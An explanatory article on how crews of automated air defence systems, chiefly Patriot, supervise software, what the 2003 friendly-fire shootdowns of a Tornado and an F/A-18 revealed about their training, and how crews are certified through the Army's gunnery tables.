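# Training and certifying the crews of automated air defence systems

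## What the crew of an automated air defence system does

An automated air defence system links radars, computers and missile launchers or guns. Its software finds aircraft and missiles, sorts them by type and allegiance, and recommends an attack or carries one out. A small crew supervises, which largely means watching the computer work. The best documented of these systems is Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the US Army fielded in the 1980s against aircraft and later adapted to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. The Army has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans three more (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System*). The training of Patriot crews became a public question after Patriot units mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

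### The battery and its crew

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, a set of radio masts and a van called the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), only the van has people in it during an air battle. The crew runs the radar and launchers from there by remote control.

Three people work in the van. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or a warrant officer, is in charge and normally decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant sits at the second console and operates the launchers. A communications operator, who is not strictly an air defender, handles reports and keeps a log of critical actions. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) interviewed trainers and watched crews fight simulated battles for *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills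 Trainer*, and found that duties were less strictly divided in practice. In proficient crews, the officer and the assistant knew each other's duties and often worked over each other's shoulders. The assistant is normally a sergeant, but the researchers saw more junior soldiers in the post, including one private who filled it routinely. A battery needs three such crews to operate around the clock in eight-hour shifts.

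The battalion has its own control van, where the tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles. A panel between them shows the status of every battery, according to the Army handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*. One battalion van can direct up to six batteries. The tactical director discusses the identity of tracks with the brigade on one voice circuit, while the assistant handles engagements on another. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, reported that the Air Force, above the brigade, still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot, a restriction dating from the 2003 shootdowns.

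### One radar contact, from detection to intercept

By the time the radar finds an unknown object flying towards a defended airfield, the crew has already done part of its work. The tactical control officer has entered the air defence plan, the airspace control orders and any special instructions for the theatre, and must update them as new orders arrive. The operators have pointed the radar and switched on its transmitter. The computer then steers the beam electronically and searches without further help.

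When the radar detects an object, the software opens a track, which is the system's record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. The radar can follow more than 100 tracks at once. The software then classifies the track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the emissions of radars like Patriot's. The classification affects how long the crew thinks it has to act, and under some rules of engagement it determines whether the battery may fire in self-defence. The operators sit in a closed van and cannot see the object, but they can query the system to confirm or disconfirm the classification. Hawley lists such queries among the things the Army began to teach after 2003, when the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

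To find out whose object it is, the system next sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer. A valid answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because equipment fails and people set codes wrongly. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual listed six possible identities: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. Operators could leave identification to the software or do it by hand. The crew can probably contribute most at this step, because they are in voice contact with the battalion and other batteries and may know things about the day's flying that never reached the computer.

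The software also ranks the tracks by threat and recommends which to engage. In semi-automatic mode, an officer then decides whether to fire. The officer must determine whether the track is hostile, whether it is a valid target under the rules of engagement, and whether the battery has permission to shoot. Graves and colleagues write that checking methodically puts the defended site at risk, while hurrying may kill a friendly aircrew. They add that letting a hostile weapon through could be far worse than killing a friendly aircrew if the weapon carried a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead, though they knew of no recent American combat decision that had let one through.

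To fire, the assistant brings the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the "engage" switch. The computer carries out the rest of the launch, sending the command to a launcher, loading guidance data into the missile and running the countdown. A launcher can be ready to fire in less than nine seconds.

Once the missile is in the air, the radar acquires it and the computer guides it towards the target. Near the end of its flight, the older type of missile picks up radar energy reflected from the target and relays what it receives to the computer on the ground, which corrects the missile's course until the warhead explodes close to the target. The newer PAC-3 missile uses its own seeker and strikes the target directly. If the original track was false, the seeker can find a real aircraft nearby, which is how Hawley explains the loss of the American F-18 in 2003. The operators can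 still abort the missile after launch, but only during its flight. Afterwards the system evaluates and records the result, and the assistant keeps track of impacts and the remaining missiles.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The radar, consoles and crew are the same in both modes, but an inattentive crew will let a target through in semi-automatic mode and let the system fire a missile in automatic mode.

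Hawley thinks Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in kind. He says the semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot. The automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s intended to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard's computer permission to start, it mostly fought the battle on its own. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and ambiguous air, where classification mistakes are more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations poorly, and complains that automatic mode gave operators very few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

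The launchers were one such point, because a battery could keep them on standby and stay in automatic mode without firing while commanders took a second look. But if the system had already selected a target, an order to bring the launchers to ready was in effect an order to shoot, whether or not the person giving it intended that.

When Patriot first entered service, the Army's guidance told units not to use automatic mode. Ballistic missiles changed that because they leave crews much less time to act. The radar reaches somewhat more than 100 kilometres. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which is enough time to consult the battalion. A ballistic missile moving at 1.5 kilometres a second covers the same distance in about 67 seconds, and the interceptor has to launch and reach it within that time. Hawley thinks the details of such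 an engagement are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each of them, and that it needs more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army trusted the mode too much after that war.

In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past fratricides (mistaken killings of one's own or allied forces), although the system still has the capability. Hawley, however, accepts that some situations plainly require near-autonomous operation, above all a saturation attack, in which too many ballistic missiles arrive together for a crew to control each shot. The Service does not explain how crews now handle such an attack.

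The two may be compatible because, as the Service describes semi-automatic mode, the software now classifies and identifies the tracks, sends the IFF queries and produces recommendations, leaving the crew only the final yes or no. A crew could then keep pace with ballistic missiles by approving most recommendations quickly. This is an inference, and the classified procedures may differ. If it is right, the end of automatic mode ensures that a person presses the switch, but gives much less assurance of how thoroughly that person has examined the recommendation first.

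### The same job on other systems

The same is true of many other air defence systems. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) collects public information on 28 air defence systems held by at least sixty states. One is Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, whose crews also supervise software that tracks aircraft and missiles and helps to engage them. Close-in naval guns such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are a ship's last defence against missiles and leave their crews even less time. Goalkeeper can run the whole process from search to destruction, including the choice of the next target, and its reported response time is five to six seconds.

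The crew of an automated air defence system may have only seconds to make a decision. In March 2018 Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and artillery shells, fired several interceptors at what turned out to be heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza. General Zvika Haimovich, the commander of Israel's air defences, said afterwards that the system had been over-sensitive and that his people had five seconds to decide. He also insisted that there had been no human or technical error. That may be fair to the crew, but his account leaves it unclear what anyone could have done in that time.

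### Supervisory control and its difficulty

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. The person is said to be "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where people make all or most of the decisions themselves. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop for the decision to fire, but mostly supervises the classification and identification on which that decision is based.

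Designers automate a task because a machine does it faster or more reliably than a person. They then keep a person at the console to catch the machine's errors, which requires monitoring, a job people do badly. Hawley describes current systems as stuck on a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to run without human intervention and too automated for people to intervene well. He says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Hawley spent much of his career trying to improve such supervision, and he bases this strong claim on his general reading of the research as well as on Patriot. His reasons concern three weaknesses.

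Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for a rare event over long periods. Most shifts in a Patriot van bring no enemy. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence centre, asked in an email how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that sustained watching is hard mental work, that people cannot keep it up for long when nothing unusual happens, and that automation tends to increase the number of indicators they have to watch.

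Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who works each track by hand builds this picture along the way, but a supervisor may not have it when trouble starts and then has to build it under time pressure. Hawley interprets Vane's minute of panic this way. Operators who have been out of the loop notice an abnormal situation later and take longer to act on it. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a set of lecture slides on Patriot, described the operator as detached from the automation but still needing to be aware of both the missile system and the threat.

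Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. A crew can approve a mistaken recommendation to fire, or overlook a real threat because the screen shows no warning. Good performance makes the problem worse, because each correct result gives the crew more reason to stop checking. Hawley saw this across the Army before 2003, when crews learned to trust Patriot without question. General distrust doesn't solve the problem, because operators may then hold the software back during a large missile raid when they should let it work. Hawley wants crews to vary their trust with the situation, based on experience of where the system is right and where it goes wrong. This requires detailed knowledge of how the algorithms reach their results, so automation often takes more training than manual control did, contrary to the common assumption that it lets an army get by with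 less skilled operators.

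## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the findings on training

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) lists them as nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In both friendly-fire cases, the software reported a missile where there was only an aircraft, and the people supervising it did not catch the error in time.

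### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found. The ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF before the engines started, and it worked. On the way home the airmen confirmed that the IFF switches were set correctly. At 2.48 am local time, the pilot had just begun to descend towards the base and was at about 18,000 feet.

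A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its main job was to protect ground troops, but the rules of engagement also allowed it to fire in self-defence. The display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly.

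Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

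The IFF failed in both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed them.

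The Patriot crew was also short of information because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may be why the Mode 1 codes never arrived. The Board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would probably have recognised the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

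The Board described the crew as fully trained but listed their training as a contributory factor. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

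US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence. The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes because they were too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

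### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. Pilots were already wary of the Patriot. Ding (2024), who studied how software contributes to military accidents, writes that Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. Two days after the shootdown, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the F-16. The missile injured nobody.

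The battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had for weeks been seeing missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), who lived with the unit in Kuwait, reported in *Blue On Blue* for a Texas television station that its displays sometimes showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, and more often showed missile tracks where there was nothing. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

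Soldiers and commanders in the battalion said they had never seen false missile tracks before Kuwait. They struggled to work out how to tell false tracks from real ones, and Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false ones so that crews could practise. A battery in Jordan had encountered false tracks before the invasion, but an internal Army report that Riggs quotes found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

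Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to an aircraft carrier. Intelligence briefings had led the battalion to expect heavy attacks in that area by missiles with chemical warheads. According to Riggs's sources, the display of the forward battery, Echo, showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's position. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it did not resemble any false track the crew had seen before.

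The battalion's control van had the track too. According to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), as the reports came in, operators at two batteries and in the van grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The tactical director then told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, this officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The order therefore launched two interceptors. A Central Command summary, reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fits this account. According to the summary, the crew in the van ordered the battery to "launch status" and violated proper procedures in doing so, but it did not specify which procedures.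 An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director.

An operator could quickly check whether an object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft by opening what Patriot crews call track amplification data. Riggs's sources said the interceptors had launched before anyone could look. Seconds later the displays showed the target destroyed and the crews were euphoric, but the target was one of the F/A-18s, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

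Accounts differ on what the radars had picked up. Central Command wrote that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor then encountered the F/A-18 by chance. Ding describes a mechanism that could reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile trajectory. If that happened here, the same interference caused both batteries' reports, so the second report was much weaker confirmation than the crews believed. This inference is hard to test because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

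About 100 miles to the south, another battery, Alpha, nearly fired at the second F/A-18, which Alpha's display had also begun to show as a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had an order to launch, but they were further from the front and had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the crew was out of contact with the battalion. Echo had the authority to shoot, but its officers did not fire because they did not trust the system. Both accounts come from Riggs's unnamed Army sources.

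### What investigators said about training

The Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) listed training and poor interoperability as possible contributors to the friendly fire. The Army's board of inquiry, as quoted by Hawley and Mares, criticised Patriot training before the war for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment", and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares take this to mean that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way as it taught them to set up the equipment.

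The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put less emphasis on training. Its task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared far less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

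The task force also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as poorly suited to this war. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design, but it wanted operators to have more control and expected this to require new software, displays and training. The full report is classified, but Hawley and Mares quote an unclassified extract in which the task force asks for practice on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

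The Army Research Laboratory became involved because of General Vane's email about boredom and panic. Vane had read the boards' conclusions and was worried about what he called a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, then home of the Army's air defence school, and watching crews train. This work began the Patriot Vigilance project, which Army officers later extended twice.

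In October 2004, the team recommended that the Army rethink how it divided work among software, operators and commanders, so that soldiers really made the firing decisions. It also recommended reconsidering how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. Hawley thought that both crews in 2003 had done what they had been taught to do. He was not a neutral judge, since he had warned the Army about automated command and control in a 1992 paper. By his account, a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team read that paper afterwards and said it had predicted everything.

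The investigations broadly agree about training, but they were not independent of one another. The British and American boards shared evidence, Army investigators briefed the Defense Science Board, and Hawley's team started from the boards' reports. The investigations' findings are also judgments about what would have helped in two incidents, and are not based on a comparison between crews trained in different ways.

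Riggs's reporting complicates the charge that crews trusted the system absolutely, at least in the F/A-18 shootdown. The soldiers he met had seen so many false tracks that one of them, in a control station during the first Iraqi attack, wondered at first whether the missile was real. They doubted the system but had no practised way of settling those doubts in the seconds available, and on 2 April they relied on agreement between displays.

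### Why trusting every warning was a bad rule

Trust in the software had worked well against missiles. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the task force counted eight successes and one probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed success against all nine. The missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces.

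The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range and the fear of chemical warheads made the crews' task harder. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* says that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other Iraqi missiles. Even so, crews who were quick to fire and trusted the system did their main job.

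The same habits were dangerous to friendly aircraft because there were so many of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or some 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. Suppose that the software correctly labels all nine missiles as hostile, and wrongly gives that label to one friendly sortie in 20,000. The expected number of false labels is

41,000 × 1/20,000 = 2.05

and the share of all "hostile" labels that are false is

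2.05 / (2.05 + 9) ≈ 0.19.

So about 2 of 11 "hostile" labels are on friendly aircraft, even though the software labels 99.995 percent of friendly sorties correctly. This is a base-rate effect. When real targets are rare, a large share of the alarms are false even if the software seldom mistakes anything else for a target.

The rate of 1 in 20,000 is an illustration chosen to make the result match the two shootdowns, not a measurement of Patriot. Other assumptions give very different results.

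| Friendly sorties | Hostile missiles | Assumed error rate | Expected false labels | Share of "hostile" labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 19% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 2,000 | 20.5 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.05% |

The bottom row shows a hypothetical heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the area. Firing at everything labelled "hostile" is a reasonable rule in that case, but with the same software it is a bad rule in a war like that of 2003. The console can look the same in both cases, so a crew needs to know what else is flying.

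The share of false missile labels in 2003 was probably well above 2 in 11. Riggs described hundreds of false tracks, yet US crews fired on only two targets by mistake. If he was right, the crews, helped by the pause that standby gave them, were already rejecting most of the errors.

Ignoring the software would have been no better, since nine of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on were real ballistic missiles that might have carried chemical weapons. A crew needs a second piece of evidence, such as the object's speed or word from the battalion about friendly flights, and it needs to know which labels to doubt most. The software was wrong about one of the ten targets it labelled ballistic missiles, and about the only one it labelled an anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. One wrong anti-radiation label proves little about the software, but it supports the British Board's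 view that the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

The calculation also treats every sortie as equally risky, but errors were more likely where an aircraft's IFF had failed or where several radars overlapped. A crew that knows this can reserve its checks for those situations and act quickly in the others.

### How much better training could have changed

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk substantially, and traces the problem to how the Army had bought software years earlier. Raytheon moved in sequence from requirements to design to testing, and operators tried the product only when it was too late to change the basic design. Crews at the console then had very little time or information with which to overrule a classification. Ding argues that investigators had little reason to look as far back as procurement, because military officers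 usually staff accident boards and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, treats operator error as a product of the operator's working environment.

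Ding's argument is mostly convincing for the Tornado. The British Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and training the Patriot crew could not have repaired the aircraft's IFF. Training could mainly have persuaded them to wait. That would probably have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar and perhaps be killed. To take that risk sensibly, the crew needed to know that the software was prone to confuse aircraft with such missiles. Ding notes that testers had discovered this before the war, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. Although the fault was in the software, warning crews about it would have been far quicker than redesigning the software.

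Training probably mattered more in the F/A-18 shootdown. The target's speed was available on the console, and the tactical director misjudged the effect of a routine order. Alpha's officers faced the pair's other aircraft, checked its flight data and did not fire. They had more time, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a crew could catch the error with the equipment it had.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts call stringent training necessary for human control of such weapons but "not a panacea". The order to ready the launchers illustrates the limits of training. With better training, the tactical director might have remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode. A design in which readying a launcher could not also fire it would have protected the pilot even if the director forgot.

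## How Patriot crews are trained and certified

Patriot soldiers first learn to operate the equipment as individuals at an Army school. The battery they join then trains them as crews and tests them through twelve numbered steps called the gunnery tables. Graves and colleagues, who did their research between 2014 and 2016, give the fullest public account of the schools. The most detailed descriptions of the tables date from 2004 to 2008. The Army was still using the tables in April 2026, but some of the details below may have changed since these sources were written.

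### The schools

In 2014–16 new enlisted operators took a 20-week course. They learned some basic tactics and how to position and set up a battery's parts, maintain its communications and identification equipment, and report its status. They used the screens and controls of the engagement control station only in the later phases, on real hardware and simulators. Some graduates then went straight to a control station, but most took other jobs in a battery or battalion.

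Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, had much longer preparation. The Army chose them from sergeants who had done well on Patriot, normally staff sergeants or above with at least two years in a leadership job. It preferred applicants who had also spent two years at a console or in charge of maintenance. Their basic course lasted 35 weeks and covered maintenance and logistics as well as tactics. The tactics phase took six or seven of those weeks and followed the first four gunnery tables. To graduate, a student needed 80 percent on every exam, including a simulated air battle.

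Lieutenants came to air defence from university or a military academy, and most had no experience of it. They spent six and a half weeks on general leadership and planning, then 12 weeks on air defence as a whole. Only a fraction of the air defence training covered Patriot, because most of the lieutenants were going to units without it. The Patriot instruction for future tactical control officers covered switches and indicators, starting the system, mapping the terrain around the radar, reports, faults and engagement decisions. Graves and colleagues describe this instruction as familiarisation.

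Every tactical control officer the researchers watched was a lieutenant, although senior sergeants sometimes filled the post. These officers had usually received less schooling on Patriot than the assistant at the next console, and had to learn most of the job in the battery.

Ten years earlier, people in Patriot units had already told Hawley and Mares that soldiers officially left the operators' course certified at Table IV, the basic individual standard. The battery trainers who received them generally did not think they met it, and some said the same of new lieutenants. Hawley and Mares did not take a side, but they thought new soldiers would benefit from reviewing the basics anyway, especially if more than a month had passed since school.

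### The gunnery tables

Soldiers work through the tables in order. Table IV certifies an individual, Table VIII certifies a crew for a real mission, and Table XII certifies the crew at an advanced level. The other tables are lessons and rehearsals for those three tests. The summary below follows the task list of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment (5-7 ADA), which Hawley and Mares reprinted in 2007.

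| Table | Who | Content | Level of simulated air battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Individual | Setting up, starting, maintaining and packing up the equipment | None |
| II | Individual | Switches, display symbols, data pages and alert states | None |
| III | Individual | Battalion procedures, Patriot's capabilities, first air battles | 1–4 |
| IV | Individual | Basic certification | 5 |
| V | Crew | Planning a defence, entering airspace orders, air battles | 6–9 |
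| VI | Crew | Moving and setting up the battery by day | None |
| VII | Crew | Rehearsal of Tables V and VI together | Not stated |
| VIII | Crew | Intermediate certification | 11 |
| IX | Crew | Harder planning and air battles | 12–15 |
| X | Crew | Moving and setting up the battery at night | None |
| XI | Crew | Rehearsal of Tables IX and X together | Not stated |
| XII | Crew | Advanced certification | 16 |

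The levels in the last column are Reticle Aim Levels, the difficulty grades of a simulated Patriot air battle. The 2004 edition of the Army's gunnery manual, Field Manual 3-01.86, had 17 of them, each with scenarios that trainers could adapt. At levels 6 to 11, a battle lasted 45 to 60 minutes and had to include hostile aircraft, ballistic missile raids of a minimum size and equipment failures. Hawley and Mares call level 5 a low-intensity battle, level 11 a mid-intensity one and level 16 a high-intensity one.

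The levels stop soldiers from attempting air battles beyond their skill. They seem to measure difficulty mainly by how much happens at once. Judging by the public descriptions, a crew could complete every level without seeing a false missile track of the kind that appeared in 2003, unless the scenario's writer chose to include one.

Examiners come from further outside the soldiers' own unit as the tests become more important. Under the 2004 manual, the battery ran the basic tests, and a maintenance officer from the brigade usually gave the exams. The brigade was responsible for Tables V to XII and typically borrowed evaluators from its other battalions when it could. But when a battalion at Fort Hood in Texas took its Table VIII tests in May 2015, one of the evaluators timing the soldiers belonged to that same battalion (Lessmeister, 2015, *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*).

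### One sergeant's route through the tables

The 5-7 ADA programme gave a new soldier 90 days from arrival to pass Table IV, 180 days to pass Table VIII and 270 days to pass Table XII. Hawley and Mares include two sample progress forms, which bear a different battalion's name and dates from 1994. The people on the forms may be invented, but the dates mostly fit the programme.

On the forms, a Sergeant Jones joins a battery on 4 April. Jones passes Table I a month later, after practising setting up the control station and radar, starting the computer both automatically and by hand, and checking the power plant and radios. Table II follows within five days and requires Jones to know the function of every switch and data page on the console and to recognise Patriot's symbols. For Table III, Jones learns the battalion's procedures, learns when to repair a fault and when to fight on with it, and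 begins simulated air battles.

Jones takes the Table IV test on 10 June, 67 days after arriving. The test has three main parts. In one, Jones prepares the control station for action and starts the system, including a map of the terrain around the radar. In another, Jones fights an air battle at level 5. The third tests knowledge of the system, the battalion's procedures and the reports an operator has to make. Every crew member also needs a licence to drive their equipment.

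Jones now trains with a crew, as tactical control assistant, with Second Lieutenant Farrell as tactical control officer and Specialist Lease operating the communications. They pass Table VIII together on 10 September. The deadline is counted from each person's arrival, so this is day 159 for Jones but day 177 for Farrell, who arrived earlier and has three days left. Lease has been in the battery for more than ten months, well beyond the limit. The form does not show whether Lease had already certified with another crew.

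The advanced block goes much faster. Jones completes Tables IX, X and XI in one week at the end of September, and the crew passes Table XII on 24 October, 203 days after Jones arrived and 44 days after Table VIII.

After that, 5-7 ADA crews moved on to what the battalion called sustainment training. They read manuals, attended tactical seminars and took periodic refreshers for as long as they stayed in the unit. Hawley and Mares liked the structure of the programme but considered a crew that had just passed Table VIII to be novices. They also warned commanders not to confuse certified soldiers, who have passed the required test, with qualified ones, who can do the job in unfamiliar conditions.

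### What a crew does at Table VIII

A unit must pass Table VIII before it can deploy. Sergeant First Class Kevin Timmons, the Fort Hood battalion's master evaluator, told Lessmeister that a pass shows a unit is "trained and ready to assume a real world mission" anywhere. His battalion had spent several weeks living and working as if it were already deployed.

Much of the test is physical work. A reconnaissance team surveys a new site. The soldiers pack up the battery's equipment (march order), drive it there in convoy, and set it up again (emplacement) until lights in the control station show green for each launcher. They also reload missiles and run a command post, and may have to do all of this in protective gear against nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *ADA prepares for expeditionary force mission* (Robertson, 2014) lists much the same components, along with communications and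 maintenance.

Only two of the seven tasks on 5-7 ADA's list for Table VIII concerned the air battle, one against aircraft and one against ballistic missiles. The list for Table XII repeated all seven tasks word for word. Table XII was harder because the air battle was at a higher level and the battery had to move and set up in the dark.

Sample score sheets from 2008 show how evaluators marked a crew. The sheet for setting up the control station has 47 steps, from parking the truck and chocking its wheels to reporting that the crew is ready to fight. A crew starts with 100 points and needs 70 to pass. It loses six points for each step it misses and three for each it gets wrong. At Table VIII, it has 45 minutes to become able to fire and an hour to reach its full alert state. A crew that exceeds the maximum time loses 31 points, so it fails even if it does everything else perfectly.

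The air battle sheet starts at 200 points, with a pass mark of 140. If a crew engages a friendly aircraft by mistake, it loses 61 points and fails:

200 − 61 = 139

If a crew error lets an enemy aircraft or missile get through to something the battery is defending, it loses 30. An otherwise perfect crew can therefore let two through and still pass:

200 − (2 × 30) = 140

So the scoring penalised shooting at a friendly aircraft more heavily than letting an enemy through. The first item on the sheet also covered protecting friendly forces, and the evaluator was supposed to question the crew about IFF procedures and airspace orders. But a crew risks the 61 points only if the scenario includes friendly aircraft that it could plausibly mistake for enemies. A scenario with many hostile missiles and few friendly aircraft would test little of what went wrong in 2003.

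Crews can pass certification without ever launching a missile. Few do live-fire training, and most exercises are digital simulations (Robertson, 2015). Robertson's report, *31st ADA Brigade Patriot crews fire*, covers one of the exceptions, a battery that drove from Oklahoma to a range in New Mexico in December 2014 to set up and fire.

Table VIII is still the standard. A battery at Fort Hood took it in February 2026 to test how well its crews could detect, track and engage simulated threats (Epperley (2026), in *1-62 ADA Conducts Table 8 Gunnery Drill to Build Air Defense Readiness*). In April a warrant officer in the same battalion described its value mainly as practice in moving, setting up and taking down the equipment quickly, so that an enemy has less chance of finding it (Epperley (2026), in *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance*). This speed may well save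 a crew's lives, but practising it does not help console operators tell an aircraft from a missile.

### How many crews, and how often

A battery needs at least two certified crews for its engagement control station. Graves and colleagues found that both were supposed to hold Table VIII and Table XII, and that a third crew, needed for round-the-clock operations, would also meet the minimum standard. Under the 2004 manual, a battery also had to keep five launcher crews, two missile reload teams, a reconnaissance team and one crew each for the radar, power plant, antenna masts and command post. The battalion's control van needed two crews. A battery lost its certification if it fell below these numbers or if one of its equipment crews failed an evaluation.

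The same manual required crews to repeat Table VIII every 180 days until they passed Table XII, which they then had to repeat every year. Robertson's 2014 article also reports that air defence units typically certify at Table VIII twice a year. Deployments can interrupt this schedule. One of the Fort Hood batteries that certified in May 2015 had not attempted the test as a whole battery since returning from a 2014 deployment to Southwest Asia.

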